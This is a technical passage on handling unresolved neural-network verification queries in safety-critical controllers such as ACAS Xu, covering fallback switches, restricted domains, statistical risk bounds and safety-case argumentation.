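Some properties are wrong. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) checked the ten properties from *Reluplex* against the lookup tables that the networks are meant to replace. Four of the ten properties fail on at least one of the five tables, each of which covers one previous advisory. Property φ7, which bans strong turns at large vertical separation, fails on two. A network that copied those two tables perfectly would violate φ7, so no amount of computing time could prove that the property holds. A property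 should therefore be checked against the reference system, where one exists, before any long verification run.

### Asking about the whole system

A team can also replace questions about the network alone with a *closed-loop* question about the network and the machine it steers. For ACAS Xu, that question is whether the aircraft ever collide. One bad advisory may do no harm if the next one, a second later, corrects it. A network can also satisfy every property on a list and still steer the aircraft into a collision through a series of individually acceptable turns.

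Most closed-loop tools follow the system for a limited time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted 12 such benchmarks. In one, a car's cruise control must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. At each step, the tools compute a set that contains every state the system can reach, then use that set to compute the next one, so approximation errors can accumulate. A query about a long period can therefore end in "unknown" for the same reason as the original queries, because the approximation is too loose.

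Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid following the system through time. Their method has three steps, which a simplified cruise control can illustrate:

1. Engineers describe a set of safe states. A car that closes in on the one ahead at speed *v* and can brake at rate *B* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*B*) to stop closing in. At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. The safe states are those with more distance than this.
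2. They describe which accelerations are allowed in each safe state and prove, with a theorem prover, that a controller that chooses only allowed accelerations never leaves the safe states.
3. A neural network verifier checks that the network chooses an allowed acceleration in every safe state.

If the last check succeeds and the physical model is right, the car never crashes, however long the trip. The third step is an ordinary query about the network, but it often allows a range of accelerations where a property written by hand might demand one particular response, which can leave a larger margin. However, the condition contains *v*², and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore split such a query into linear ones and treat the remaining approximation errors exactly. They proved safety without a time limit for a vertical collision-avoidance system in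 some scenarios. In unsafe scenarios, their tool listed all the regions with counterexamples, which engineers can use to design a fallback.

### Keeping the network out

The team can forbid the system to operate in a region that stays unresolved. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports collisions found in a closed-loop analysis of the prototype networks. Many involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so the researchers restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then proved the system safe, with its measurements rounded to a grid, by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, with a counterexample at 964.1.

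That restriction would be useless in practice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ACAS X standards cap ground speed at 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. The proved range therefore overlaps permitted speeds by only 13 feet per second. Before relying on a restricted domain, a team should work out how much of the intended operation it still covers.

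The alternative is to let the system enter the region but have something else make the decisions there. A switch can work on either side of the network:

- An input check looks up whether the current state lies in an unresolved region and, if so, hands control to a fallback.
- An output check lets the network decide and then tests whether its decision is safe in the current state. In the cruise-control example, it would replace any forbidden acceleration with full braking.

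An output check can work without a list of unresolved regions, but it needs a rule for recognising safe decisions. Such a rule is rarely available for image classifiers, because a program that could check whether "cat" was the right answer would make the network unnecessary.

### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

ACAS Xu has an unusually good fallback in its original lookup table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed a hybrid in which networks replace the table only where they provably agree with it. They constructed it as follows:

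1. They divided the input space into boxes along the grid of the table, so that every corner of a box has a table entry.
2. For each box, they listed the advisories that the table gives there. In 87 percent of the boxes, there was only one.
3. They asked a verifier whether every advisory that the network can give anywhere in the box is on the list.
4. They used DeepPoly, a fast incomplete verifier, on all the boxes, which took 14 to 16 minutes for each set of networks. Two complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly left unknown.
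5. They stored every box without a proof, along with its part of the table, in a "safety net".

In flight, a check module checks whether the current state is in one of the stored boxes. If it is, the advisory comes from the table, and otherwise it comes from the network.

This design makes an unknown verdict harmless because it treats a box in which the verifier fails like a box with a counterexample. Storing the limits of each such box takes 24 bytes, but accounts of the total differ. The original paper's text gives about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 170 boxes, for each of its two chosen network designs, while Christensen and colleagues report its figures as 162 and 39 kilobytes. Even 162 kilobytes corresponds to about 2 percent of the boxes. The earlier ACAS Xu networks needed 974 kilobytes, so the choice of network made a large difference to storage.

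The guarantee covers only part of the operating range. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only encounters without vertical separation, which reduced the input space from 36.8 million boxes to 304,000. They argue that decisions at lower speeds are mostly similar, but this is not a proof. If each remaining box took as long on average, the complete verifiers would need 240 to 320 days on the same hardware, although many machines could share the work.

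### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues rebuilt the design for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They replaced the verifier with a plain comparison at every grid point and stored the points where the network was wrong. At run time, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before consulting the stored list or the network. The network therefore receives only inputs that have been checked, and there are no unknown verdicts.

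| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

To shrink the stored list, the researchers compared networks with three activation functions, various depths and widths, and two ways of encoding the answer. ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units did best. Training small networks to output only the right advisory, without the scores of the others, reduced the stored share at least tenfold.

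The original table-based systems interpolate between grid points, while the rebuilt ones round to them, so the two can give different advice between grid points even though they match at every one. The method also depends on having few inputs. The researchers estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. For networks that take photographs, listing every possible input is infeasible.

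Boniol and colleagues removed the network and stored the advisories of each ACAS Xu table in a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart made of yes-or-no questions about the input, with identical branches merged. The five diagrams take up about 12 megabytes, compared with 4.7 gigabytes for the tables, and reproduce every advisory exactly. But they leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu has to combine when there are several intruders, so they cannot handle those encounters.

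Their comparison also shows that average accuracy can mislead. Five of the earlier networks, one per table, matched the tables on 92 to 99 percent of the states that need no manoeuvre, but on only 57 to 70 percent of the states that need a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from changes to the tables, because the networks were trained on an early version, according to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Even so, teams that have an exact reference and few inputs should first ask whether they need a network at all, though no such table exists for perception tasks.

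### What the switch must do

A fallback makes part of the safety argument depend on the switch instead of the network, so the team has to prove several things about the switch.

The switch must detect every unresolved state, including those on the border between two boxes. It must also use exactly the same input values as the network. If the switch rounds a distance of 4,999.9 feet to 5,000 and the network does not, the switch may place the aircraft in a verified box while the network receives an input from the unresolved box next to it. A sensor error is a different problem because it affects the table and the network equally.

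The switch must act in time. ACAS X issues one advisory per second, and Christensen and colleagues measured average decision times of 20 and 46 microseconds on a desktop processor, which leaves ample time. The worst-case decision time on the aircraft's own hardware matters more than these averages.

The fallback must also be able to keep the system safe from any state in which it takes over. In the cruise-control example, a car closing in at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to brake. If the switch checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel another metre before the switch reacts, so the switch has to intervene while the gap is at least 11 metres. Handing over at 8 metres would cause a crash even with a perfect fallback. The team should also test repeated switching, since two controllers that are each safe alone may issue contradictory commands in alternate seconds.

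Frequent use of the fallback is a warning sign. If the fallback makes most of the decisions, the network contributes little, and the system might be simpler and safer without it.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Some regions may remain that no proof covers and no fallback can serve. Accepting them can be reasonable if the system rarely enters them or if a violation there does little harm. A rough limit on the rate of harm is

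harmful events per hour ≤ *e* × *u* × *s*,

where *e* is the number of times per hour that the system enters an unresolved region, *u* is an upper limit on the chance that it meets a violation there, and *s* is the chance that a violation causes harm.

Suppose a system enters such regions once every 20 hours, so *e* is 0.05. If 4,603 random entries contain no violation, *u* is at most 0.001, with the same 99 percent confidence as before. If one violation in ten would cause a collision, the collision rate is at most 0.000005 per hour, or one in 200,000 hours. Regulators of large passenger aircraft expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, so this risk would be unacceptable there. If every violation led only to an unnecessary turn, the rate would be at most one such turn in 20,000 hours, which most operators could probably tolerate.

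More samples would lower the limit, and about 23 million sampled entries without a violation would bring it to one collision in a billion hours. A desktop computer could run the network that many times in about eight minutes, assuming one decision per entry and the speed Christensen and colleagues measured for HCAS. Drawing the samples from the encounters that the system will really meet is harder. An encounter that makes up one in ten million entries could account for half of the permitted risk, and no team knows its operating conditions that precisely. For catastrophic harm, sampling therefore cannot replace a proof or a fallback.

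The estimate of *e* can also be wrong, but the team can check it after deployment by logging every entry into an unresolved region. If the system enters these regions once an hour instead of once every 20 hours, the risk is 20 times higher than the team accepted, and the team needs to reconsider its decision. If an attacker can choose the inputs, *e* and *u* have no stable values, and only a limit on severity, which the proved bound sometimes provides, can justify accepting the region.

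## Writing unresolved queries into the safety argument

A safety case has to state what the developer knows about every part of the operating domain, including the parts where the verifier returned "unknown". In the earlier invented example, the developer divided the domain into 10,000 boxes, and the tools verified 9,600, falsified 30 and left 370 unresolved. If a fallback already takes over from the network in the 30 falsified boxes, the relevant part of the safety case could read as follows, where "the controller" means the network, the switch and the fallback together.

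| Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| C | The controller never issues a forbidden command anywhere in its operating domain. | C1, C2, C3 and W |
| W | The three groups of boxes cover the whole domain, and the list of forbidden commands includes every dangerous one. | Hazard analysis and a check of the box boundaries |
| C1 | It never issues one in the 9,600 verified boxes. | Proofs that a separate program has checked |
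| C2 | It never issues one in the 30 falsified boxes. | Proofs about the switch and the fallback |
| C3 | It never issues one in the 370 unresolved boxes. | Failed attacks and proved bounds |
| D, a defeater of C3 | The network may issue one in these boxes, because nobody has proved that it does not. | The verifier's log |

W is easy to overlook. If there were a gap between two boxes, or a dangerous command were missing from the list, C could be false even if every other claim were true.

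C3 has the same form as C1, but its evidence is much weaker, because a failed attack and a negative bound are both compatible with a violation. As long as D stands, the fragment does not establish C, however good the evidence about the other 9,630 boxes is. The developer can respond to D in several ways, which lead to different top claims:

| Response | Top claim afterwards | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
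| Verify the 370 boxes | Unchanged | More proofs |
| Extend the fallback to them | Unchanged | Proofs that the switch and the fallback work there too |
| Remove them from the operating domain | The controller never issues a forbidden command outside the 370 listed boxes. | Proof that the system cannot enter them |
| Limit the violations instead of excluding them | The controller issues forbidden commands in at most 0.0004 percent of operating time, with 99 percent confidence. | 4,603 random states from these boxes without a violation |

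The last claim uses the sampling limit calculated earlier. It is weaker than C because it allows violations.

*Defeater Cards* proposes a written record for each defeater, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgment, and its severity. According to *Defeater Cards* (2026), the record matters most when a developer dismisses a defeater, since reviewers can then check the reasoning. If the developer chose the last response, the record for D might contain:

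| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The tools found neither a proof nor a counterexample in 370 boxes. |
| Assumptions | The system spends 0.4 percent of its time there, the sampled states resemble those it will meet, and nobody can choose its inputs. |
| Severity | One forbidden command can cause a collision. |
| Response | The developer replaced C with a limit on the share of operating time. |

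If the system later moves to a new site, a reviewer can see from the assumptions that D is open again.

### "No counterexample was found, therefore safe"

If a developer attacks all 370 boxes and finds no counterexample, it does not follow that the controller is safe in them. A developer who left out D might make this mistake when defending C3.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend splitting every use of evidence into a claim about something measured and a claim about something useful. Here the measured claim is that a particular attack, with particular settings, found no counterexample, and the useful claim is that none exists. The step from the first claim to the second needs its own justification.

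Unresolved boxes are what remains after the attack has removed the boxes with easy counterexamples, so any violations left in them are the kind that this attack misses. Damage figures for bombers in the Second World War had a similar bias, because they covered only planes that returned. Those planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. Yet the engines needed the armour, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back.

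To measure how strongly evidence *E* favours a claim *C* over its negation, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a formula from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good:

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)].

The fraction is the inverse of the earlier likelihood ratio, so values above 1 favour safety. If an attack succeeds on 80 percent of unsafe boxes, the fraction for a failed attack is 5. If the attack never succeeds on unsafe boxes, as with SuperSimple's attack on SoundnessBench, the fraction is 1 and a failed attack provides no evidence.

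Even a ratio of 5 may leave many unsafe boxes undetected. Suppose 10 percent of the boxes the verifier could not prove safe are unsafe. If the attack finds nothing in a box, the odds that the box is unsafe fall from 1:9 to 1:45, a probability of about 2.2 percent. Among 370 such boxes, the developer should expect about eight to be unsafe.

Reviewers can attack the faulty argument at three points, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes as types of defeater:

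- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason why the claim might be false, such as an input in one of the boxes that produces a forbidden command.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the attack misses most known violations on networks of this design.
- An *undercutting* defeater concerns the inference. Even a good attack can miss a violation, so its failure does not imply that none exists.

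The undercutting defeater applies to every argument of this form, whatever the quality of the attack. A reviewer who meets one should therefore ask:

1. Did the attack run on every unresolved box, and did the developer fix its settings beforehand?
2. How often does it find violations that are known to exist in this network or a very similar one?
3. Why did each proof fail? A crash or an unsupported operation provides no bound.
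4. How large a violation does the proved bound still allow, and what would it do to the machine?
5. How much time does the system spend in these boxes, and can anybody steer it into them?
6. Has anyone outside the development team searched for counterexamples?

If the developer cannot answer the second question, the reviewer should give the failed attack no weight.

### How Assurance 2.0 treats the gap

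The fragment's treatment of D follows Assurance 2.0, a stricter method of writing safety cases introduced in a 2020 manifesto of the same name. Every step in the argument should be deductive, meaning the subclaims and the side-claim (W in the fragment) together imply the claim above them. The developer must also search for defeaters until nobody has a doubt left that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument that meets this standard *indefeasible*.

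In their scheme each claim is true, unsupported or false. These values follow four rules:

1. If all the subclaims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them is true.
2. If any of them is unsupported or false, the claim above is unsupported.
3. A defeater makes its target unsupported if the defeater is true or if nobody has settled it. If the developer refutes the defeater, it has no effect.
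4. An *exact defeater* is the precise negation of its target. If it is true, the target is false, and if it is false, the target is true.

In the fragment, D is open, so C3 is unsupported under rule 3. C is therefore unsupported under rule 2, regardless of the 9,600 proofs.

For a claim about a single box, the three values correspond to "verified", "unknown" and "falsified". Higher in the argument, Rule 2 loses the distinction between "unknown" and "falsified" because it treats a false subclaim like an unsupported one. Bloomfield and Rushby have a good reason for this, since a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails. But C is a claim about every state, so a single forbidden command makes it false. If there were no fallback, the developer should therefore attach the counterexamples directly to C as an exact defeater: "the controller issues a forbidden command somewhere in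 its domain". Otherwise, readers of the top claim could not distinguish a known violation from an open question.

*Eliminative argumentation* uses such negations throughout. The developer starts from "the system is unsafe" and tries to refute every reason for believing it, instead of collecting support for "the system is safe". Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. In the fragment, each box is one place where a forbidden command might occur, and each proof rules out one of these places. An unresolved box leaves the negation unrefuted, so the logical result is the same as before. The benefit is psychological, because someone who has to list reasons the system might be unsafe is less likely to write "no counterexample was found, therefore safe".

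Under this strict view of unresolved queries, developers may claim only what they have shown. The best argument for it is that any step short of deduction leaves a gap, which may hide the flaw that matters. Its main drawback is that how much they can claim depends on the verifier as well as the network. A developer who had only SuperSimple would have had to exclude 85 ACAS Xu queries that other tools later proved safe.

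Assurance 2.0 allows a developer to accept a defeater as a *residual doubt* if it poses little risk. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sorts such doubts by whether one alone would exceed the acceptable risk and whether many together would. Its example of a minor doubt that can add up is close to an unknown verdict. The example is a condition that an automatic code analyser could not decide and that people then review. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "10 might be OK, but not 100."

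The comparison is weaker than it looks. An engineer can often tell from the code that an undecided condition is a false alarm, but nobody can tell from a large network's weights that a box is safe. The number of boxes is also arbitrary, since the developer could merge the 370 boxes into 10 larger ones without making the system any safer. Exposure and severity are better grounds for accepting the doubt.

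### Letting other evidence compensate

"Unsupported" covers different situations. In one unresolved box, a strong attack may have failed and the proved bound may be just below zero, while in another the verifier may have crashed before computing anything. People who favour numerical confidence want the safety case to reflect such differences, so that good evidence of one kind can make up for missing evidence of another.

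Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report contains formulas for this purpose. They define doubt as one minus confidence, and they multiply the doubts when two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim. In their example, tests give 95 percent confidence that a program has no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90 percent, so the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

For an unresolved box, the two kinds of evidence might be a failed attack and a set of simulations without a violation. Both tend to miss violations in very small regions, so they may both miss the same one. If each gave 90 percent confidence, the total would be 99 percent only if they were independent. When independence is in doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby offer the higher of the two confidences as a cautious lower limit, which is 90 percent here, so the second kind of evidence adds nothing to the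 total.

Another of their formulas applies when subclaims cover separate parts of the problem. It weights the confidence in each part by that part's share of the concern and adds up the results. Confidences of 90, 95 and 80 percent with weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent give a total of 90.5 percent. This figure is sensible for a single event that falls into one of the parts, but it is too high for the claim that all the parts are safe, which can be at most 80 percent probable because that is the confidence in the weakest part.

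The difference is large in the fragment. Suppose the developer weights the boxes by operating time, has 99 percent confidence in the proofs, and gives the network no credit in the unresolved and falsified boxes. The weighted total is 0.9959 × 99 percent, or 98.6 percent. That is a fair estimate of the chance that the network behaves correctly at a random moment. It would be absurd to use it as confidence that the network never issues a forbidden command, because the developer has 30 counterexamples.

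Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found the same weakness in many earlier methods. For nine of the 12 proposals they examined, they found small changes to the original examples that produced implausible results. They could not test the other three this way because two had no worked example and the third's example was unsuitable. Often, a high average hid missing or contrary evidence about one hazard among many. Bloomfield and Rushby recount another case, in which reducing confidence in the hazard list's completeness from 85 to 0.01 percent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5 to 86.4 percent.

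Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods works in practice. One team tested its method on 31 master's students. When the same student judged the same argument twice, the two judgments typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-step scale. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would lead to more accurate assessments, but the survey did not measure accuracy itself.

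Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not affect their own method, because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. A subclaim with very low confidence would fail that review, so nobody would average it with the others. This answers the objection about masking but gives up the original aim. In the fragment, C3 is unsupported, so the review stops there. Numbers can help compare complete arguments, but they cannot supply the evidence that is missing when a query is unresolved.

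Another objection is that splitting a subclaim can raise the unweighted average confidence. If one subclaim has 95 percent confidence and another has 50, the average is 72.5 percent, but splitting the first into ten subclaims with 95 percent each raises it to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That answer works less well for verifiers, which often split boxes, because a proof that covers a box covers every tenth of it at least as reliably. Weighting by operating time avoids the problem, as it did for the share of unresolved queries.

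High confidence is also hard to reach when every part of an argument must hold. Barrett and colleagues found that 95 percent confidence in a fragment with only seven components required 99.3 percent confidence in each component. They used two simple calculations that Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending for general use.

The sceptics' case is stronger against numbers that express an assessor's trust in an argument than against numbers that describe the system and have data behind them, such as the share of operating time in unresolved boxes. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise developers who need explicit figures to put them inside the claim and support them with evidence there, as the last response to D does.

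A rough figure for trust in the argument can still serve as a warning. If an argument supports a risk of one accident in a million hours, but the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong, then 99 percent confidence in it gives an overall risk of

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011 per hour.

This is 11 times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt.

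### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

*Subjective logic*, a form of probabilistic reasoning, seems well suited to verifiers because it has three quantities where ordinary probability has one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses it to calculate confidence throughout a safety argument. An opinion about a statement consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1, and a base rate *a*, the probability that the statement is true without any evidence. The overall probability that the statement is true is *b* + *au*.

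The shares of verified, falsified and unresolved queries can be entered as *b*, *d* and *u*, which gives 0.96, 0.003 and 0.037 for the invented example. This is harmless up to a point, because the opinion is then another way of writing "96 to 99.7 percent". Belief is the lower end of the worst-case range for the share of true properties, and one minus disbelief is the upper end.

The trouble starts when an analyst calculates with it. In subjective logic, opinions normally come from counts of positive evidence *r* and negative evidence *s*:

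*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2),  *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2),  *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Uncertainty in this sense means having seen few cases, and it shrinks with each new case. With 9,600 proofs and 30 counterexamples, *u* is 0.02 percent. The formula does not include the 370 unresolved queries.

| How the analyst forms the opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of all queries | 96% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
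| Counts of settled queries | 99.67% | 0.31% | 0.02% |
| Opinion on "the network has no violation in any box" | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The first row keeps the unresolved queries but gives them the wrong meaning. Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution, and an uncertainty of 0.037 is what an analyst would have after only about 52 observations. With a base rate of 0.5, that distribution puts about a quarter of its probability on values that the verifier has shown to be impossible. It gives a probability of about 15 percent that fewer than 96 percent of the properties are true, which the proofs rule out, and another 10 percent that more than 99.7 percent are true, which the counterexamples rule out.

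The base rate is a further problem, because setting *a* = 0.5 assumes that half of the unresolved properties are true. Of the properties that SuperSimple left unresolved but other tools settled, 100 percent were true on safeNLP and 6 percent were true on SoundnessBench. The analyst has to measure this share instead of using the default value.

Combining opinions can also hide a gap in the evidence. Herd and colleagues work through an argument in which two subclaims support the statement that the developer has dealt with a hazard. One subclaim has no evidence, so the opinion about it is empty, with an uncertainty of 1. They combine the two opinions by *cumulative fusion*, the operation for independent evidence about the same statement, and the empty opinion has no effect. The statement gets a belief of 0.82, all of it from the other subclaim. That is reasonable when the subclaim without evidence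 is only a backup. But if an analyst fused the opinion about the verified boxes with an empty opinion about the unresolved ones, the result would be the same as if the unresolved boxes did not exist. The right operation here is conjunction, because the two opinions concern different statements that must both be true.

Conjunction assumes that the opinions rest on independent evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or model. All 10,000 queries in the example concern one network and may depend on one verifier. The three verdicts can therefore be reported as the three quantities, but using those quantities in further calculations is unsound.

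### Combining partial proof with failure-free operation

Operating experience, the most obvious evidence to supplement an incomplete proof, is rarely enough alone. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing one aircraft system for a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, so certification also relies on prior confidence from the way engineers built and checked the system.

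*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) combines the two kinds of evidence using *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full prior distribution for the probability of failure, which engineers can seldom justify. They may be able to justify a partial statement, such as 90 percent confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001 (an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, 2018). The conservative method updates every prior that fits the statement and reports the worst result, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains.

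Zhao and colleagues obtain the partial statement from a verifier:

1. The verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same throughout certain regions. Let ε be the share of future inputs that fall outside them.
2. If the proofs are right and the answer is correct everywhere in each region, the network fails on at most a share ε of inputs.
3. The verifier may have a bug, or a region may contain inputs that need a different answer. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that neither is the case. Then the probability of failure is at most ε with confidence θ.

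Now suppose that the system handles *n* independent inputs without a failure, and that the developer wants to claim a failure probability of at most *p*, where *p* is no smaller than ε. A system that fails with probability *x* survives *n* inputs with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ. The worst prior makes the favourable cases fit this record as badly as possible and the unfavourable ones as well as possible. It therefore places all of θ at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*. Bayes' rule then gives

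worst-case confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

In the invented example without a fallback, the system spends 0.41 percent of its time in unresolved or falsified boxes, so ε is 0.41 percent if each decision counts as one input. The table shows how many failure-free decisions the developer needs for 99 percent confidence when θ is 90 percent. It includes smaller values of ε to show the effect of further proofs or a fallback.

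| Share without a proof (ε) | Claimed limit on failures (*p*) | Failure-free decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41% | 1% | 404 |
| 0.41% | 0.5% | 2,653 |
| 0.41% | 0.1% | No number is enough |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 4,793 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2,663 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 2,397 |

The third row shows how unresolved queries limit what operating experience can prove. The partial statement allows a prior that assigns zero probability to every failure probability below 0.41 percent, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. To claim a failure probability below ε, the developer must settle more queries, hand more boxes to a fallback, or justify a further prior statement about smaller failure probabilities.

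The fourth row needs more decisions than the 4,603 random tests that gave a limit of 0.1 percent without any proof. The two 99 percent figures mean different things. A system with a failure rate above 0.1 percent would have at most a 1 percent chance of passing the random test, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true. Even so, proofs for 99.95 percent of inputs do not save much testing here.

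The result also depends on θ, and Zhao and colleagues say that how to establish θ rigorously is an open problem. If θ is 50 percent instead of 90, the number of decisions in the fifth row rises from 2,663 to 5,103. Graydon and Holloway's doubts about subjective numbers apply here too, although the formula makes it easy to see how much the result depends on the guess.

Independence is a harder condition to meet. Two decisions made a second apart concern nearly the same situation, so 2,663 consecutive decisions provide much less evidence than 2,663 independent tests. The developer could count whole encounters instead, but then ε has to be the share of encounters that touch an unproved box. If each encounter has 60 decisions, the 0.41 percent of decisions could be spread over as many as 24.6 percent of encounters, and the developer could not then claim a limit below 24.6 percent. *Demonstrating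 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may depend on one another.

The formula above also holds only while there are no failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers systems that have failed. If the assessor does not know what kind each failure was, the paper uses the lowest confidence over all the possibilities.

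### Do the proofs concern the real hazard?

Some safety engineers would consider most of this effort misplaced. Zhao and colleagues write that evidence of local robustness, meaning that small changes to one input do not change the answer, cannot by itself justify a claim about the safety of a whole system. Grese and Pasareanu likewise point out in *Verification of the learned model* that such guarantees cover only small regions around individual points. On this view, a few percent of unresolved queries matter little compared with everything that no query covers.

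*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes the underlying difficulty as a *semantic gap* between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. For example, nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of the pixel values that make up a camera image. A verifier can prove that slight changes in brightness do not alter the network's answer for one photograph, but an accident may involve a pedestrian in an unusual costume who resembles nothing in the test set.

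This objection is largely right for image classifiers. A new photograph almost never lies within a tiny perturbation of a test photograph, so ε in the conservative formula is close to 1, and the proofs add almost nothing to a claim about future images. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with inputs on a line, where a modest number of regions can cover most of the space.

The objection is much weaker for a controller with a few physical inputs. The boxes in the fragment cover the entire operating domain. Each unresolved box is a set of distances, angles and speeds that the system may encounter, so a violation there means the controller could issue a forbidden command in operation.

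Where robustness has little to do with accidents, a developer cannot dismiss the 4 percent of queries left unresolved on that ground and still cite the 96 percent verified as evidence of safety. A reviewer can test whether robustness matters to the argument by removing C1. If the top claim loses no support, the developer should drop both the verified and the unresolved queries. Otherwise, the unresolved queries need a defeater.

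Tiny perturbations may be rare in nature, but an attacker can produce them on purpose. In a safety case about attacks, an unresolved query about a small perturbation therefore concerns the hazard directly.

### Guidance and standards

Published guidance gives developers limited help with unknown verdicts. In the University of York's collection of guidance on assuring autonomous systems, Grese and Pasareanu explain how to use proofs and learn from counterexamples, but they do not discuss queries that produce neither. They do suggest using verified regions as runtime guards, much as the hybrid ACAS Xu design does.

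York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) guides developers through the stages of building a machine-learning component and the safety argument for each. According to Burton and Herd, AMLAS stresses that safety considerations have meaning only within the wider system and its operating context. By that principle, "3.7 percent unresolved" becomes a safety finding only if the developer adds where those queries lie and what the rest of the system does there.

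The international standard on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, allows weaker claims of the kind that answered D. Herd and colleagues summarise its definition of a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the values of some property and the uncertainty about those values. "At most 0.0004 percent of operating time, with 99 percent confidence" has this form.

Standards for conventional software also accept less evidence where less is at stake. In civil aviation, DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Its three highest levels call for both high-level and low-level requirements, while the fourth calls for only high-level ones. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as a reason to let the amount of evidence vary with the risk, while insisting on a sound argument at every level. For unresolved queries, that would mean accepting shorter searches in a low-risk system but listing the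 remaining gaps as openly as in a high-risk one.

Burton and Herd wrote in 2023 that industry had not agreed on which methods are enough to evaluate machine learning in safety-critical uses, and that the relevant standards were still in development. Developers therefore need to check the current versions of the documents that apply to their product. The main candidates are DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, ISO/IEC 24029-2 on formal methods for the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers should establish whether each one gives credit for a proof that covers only part of the domain, and whether it accepts a fallback or a statistical limit for the rest. It is best to settle both points with the certifying authority before the verification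 runs begin, because the answers determine which unresolved queries are worth more computing time.

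## Large models, where nearly every query is unresolved

In the earlier examples, verifiers settled most queries, and the safety case had to account for the rest. A developer of a large language model would have almost no settled queries. Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. Their main example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

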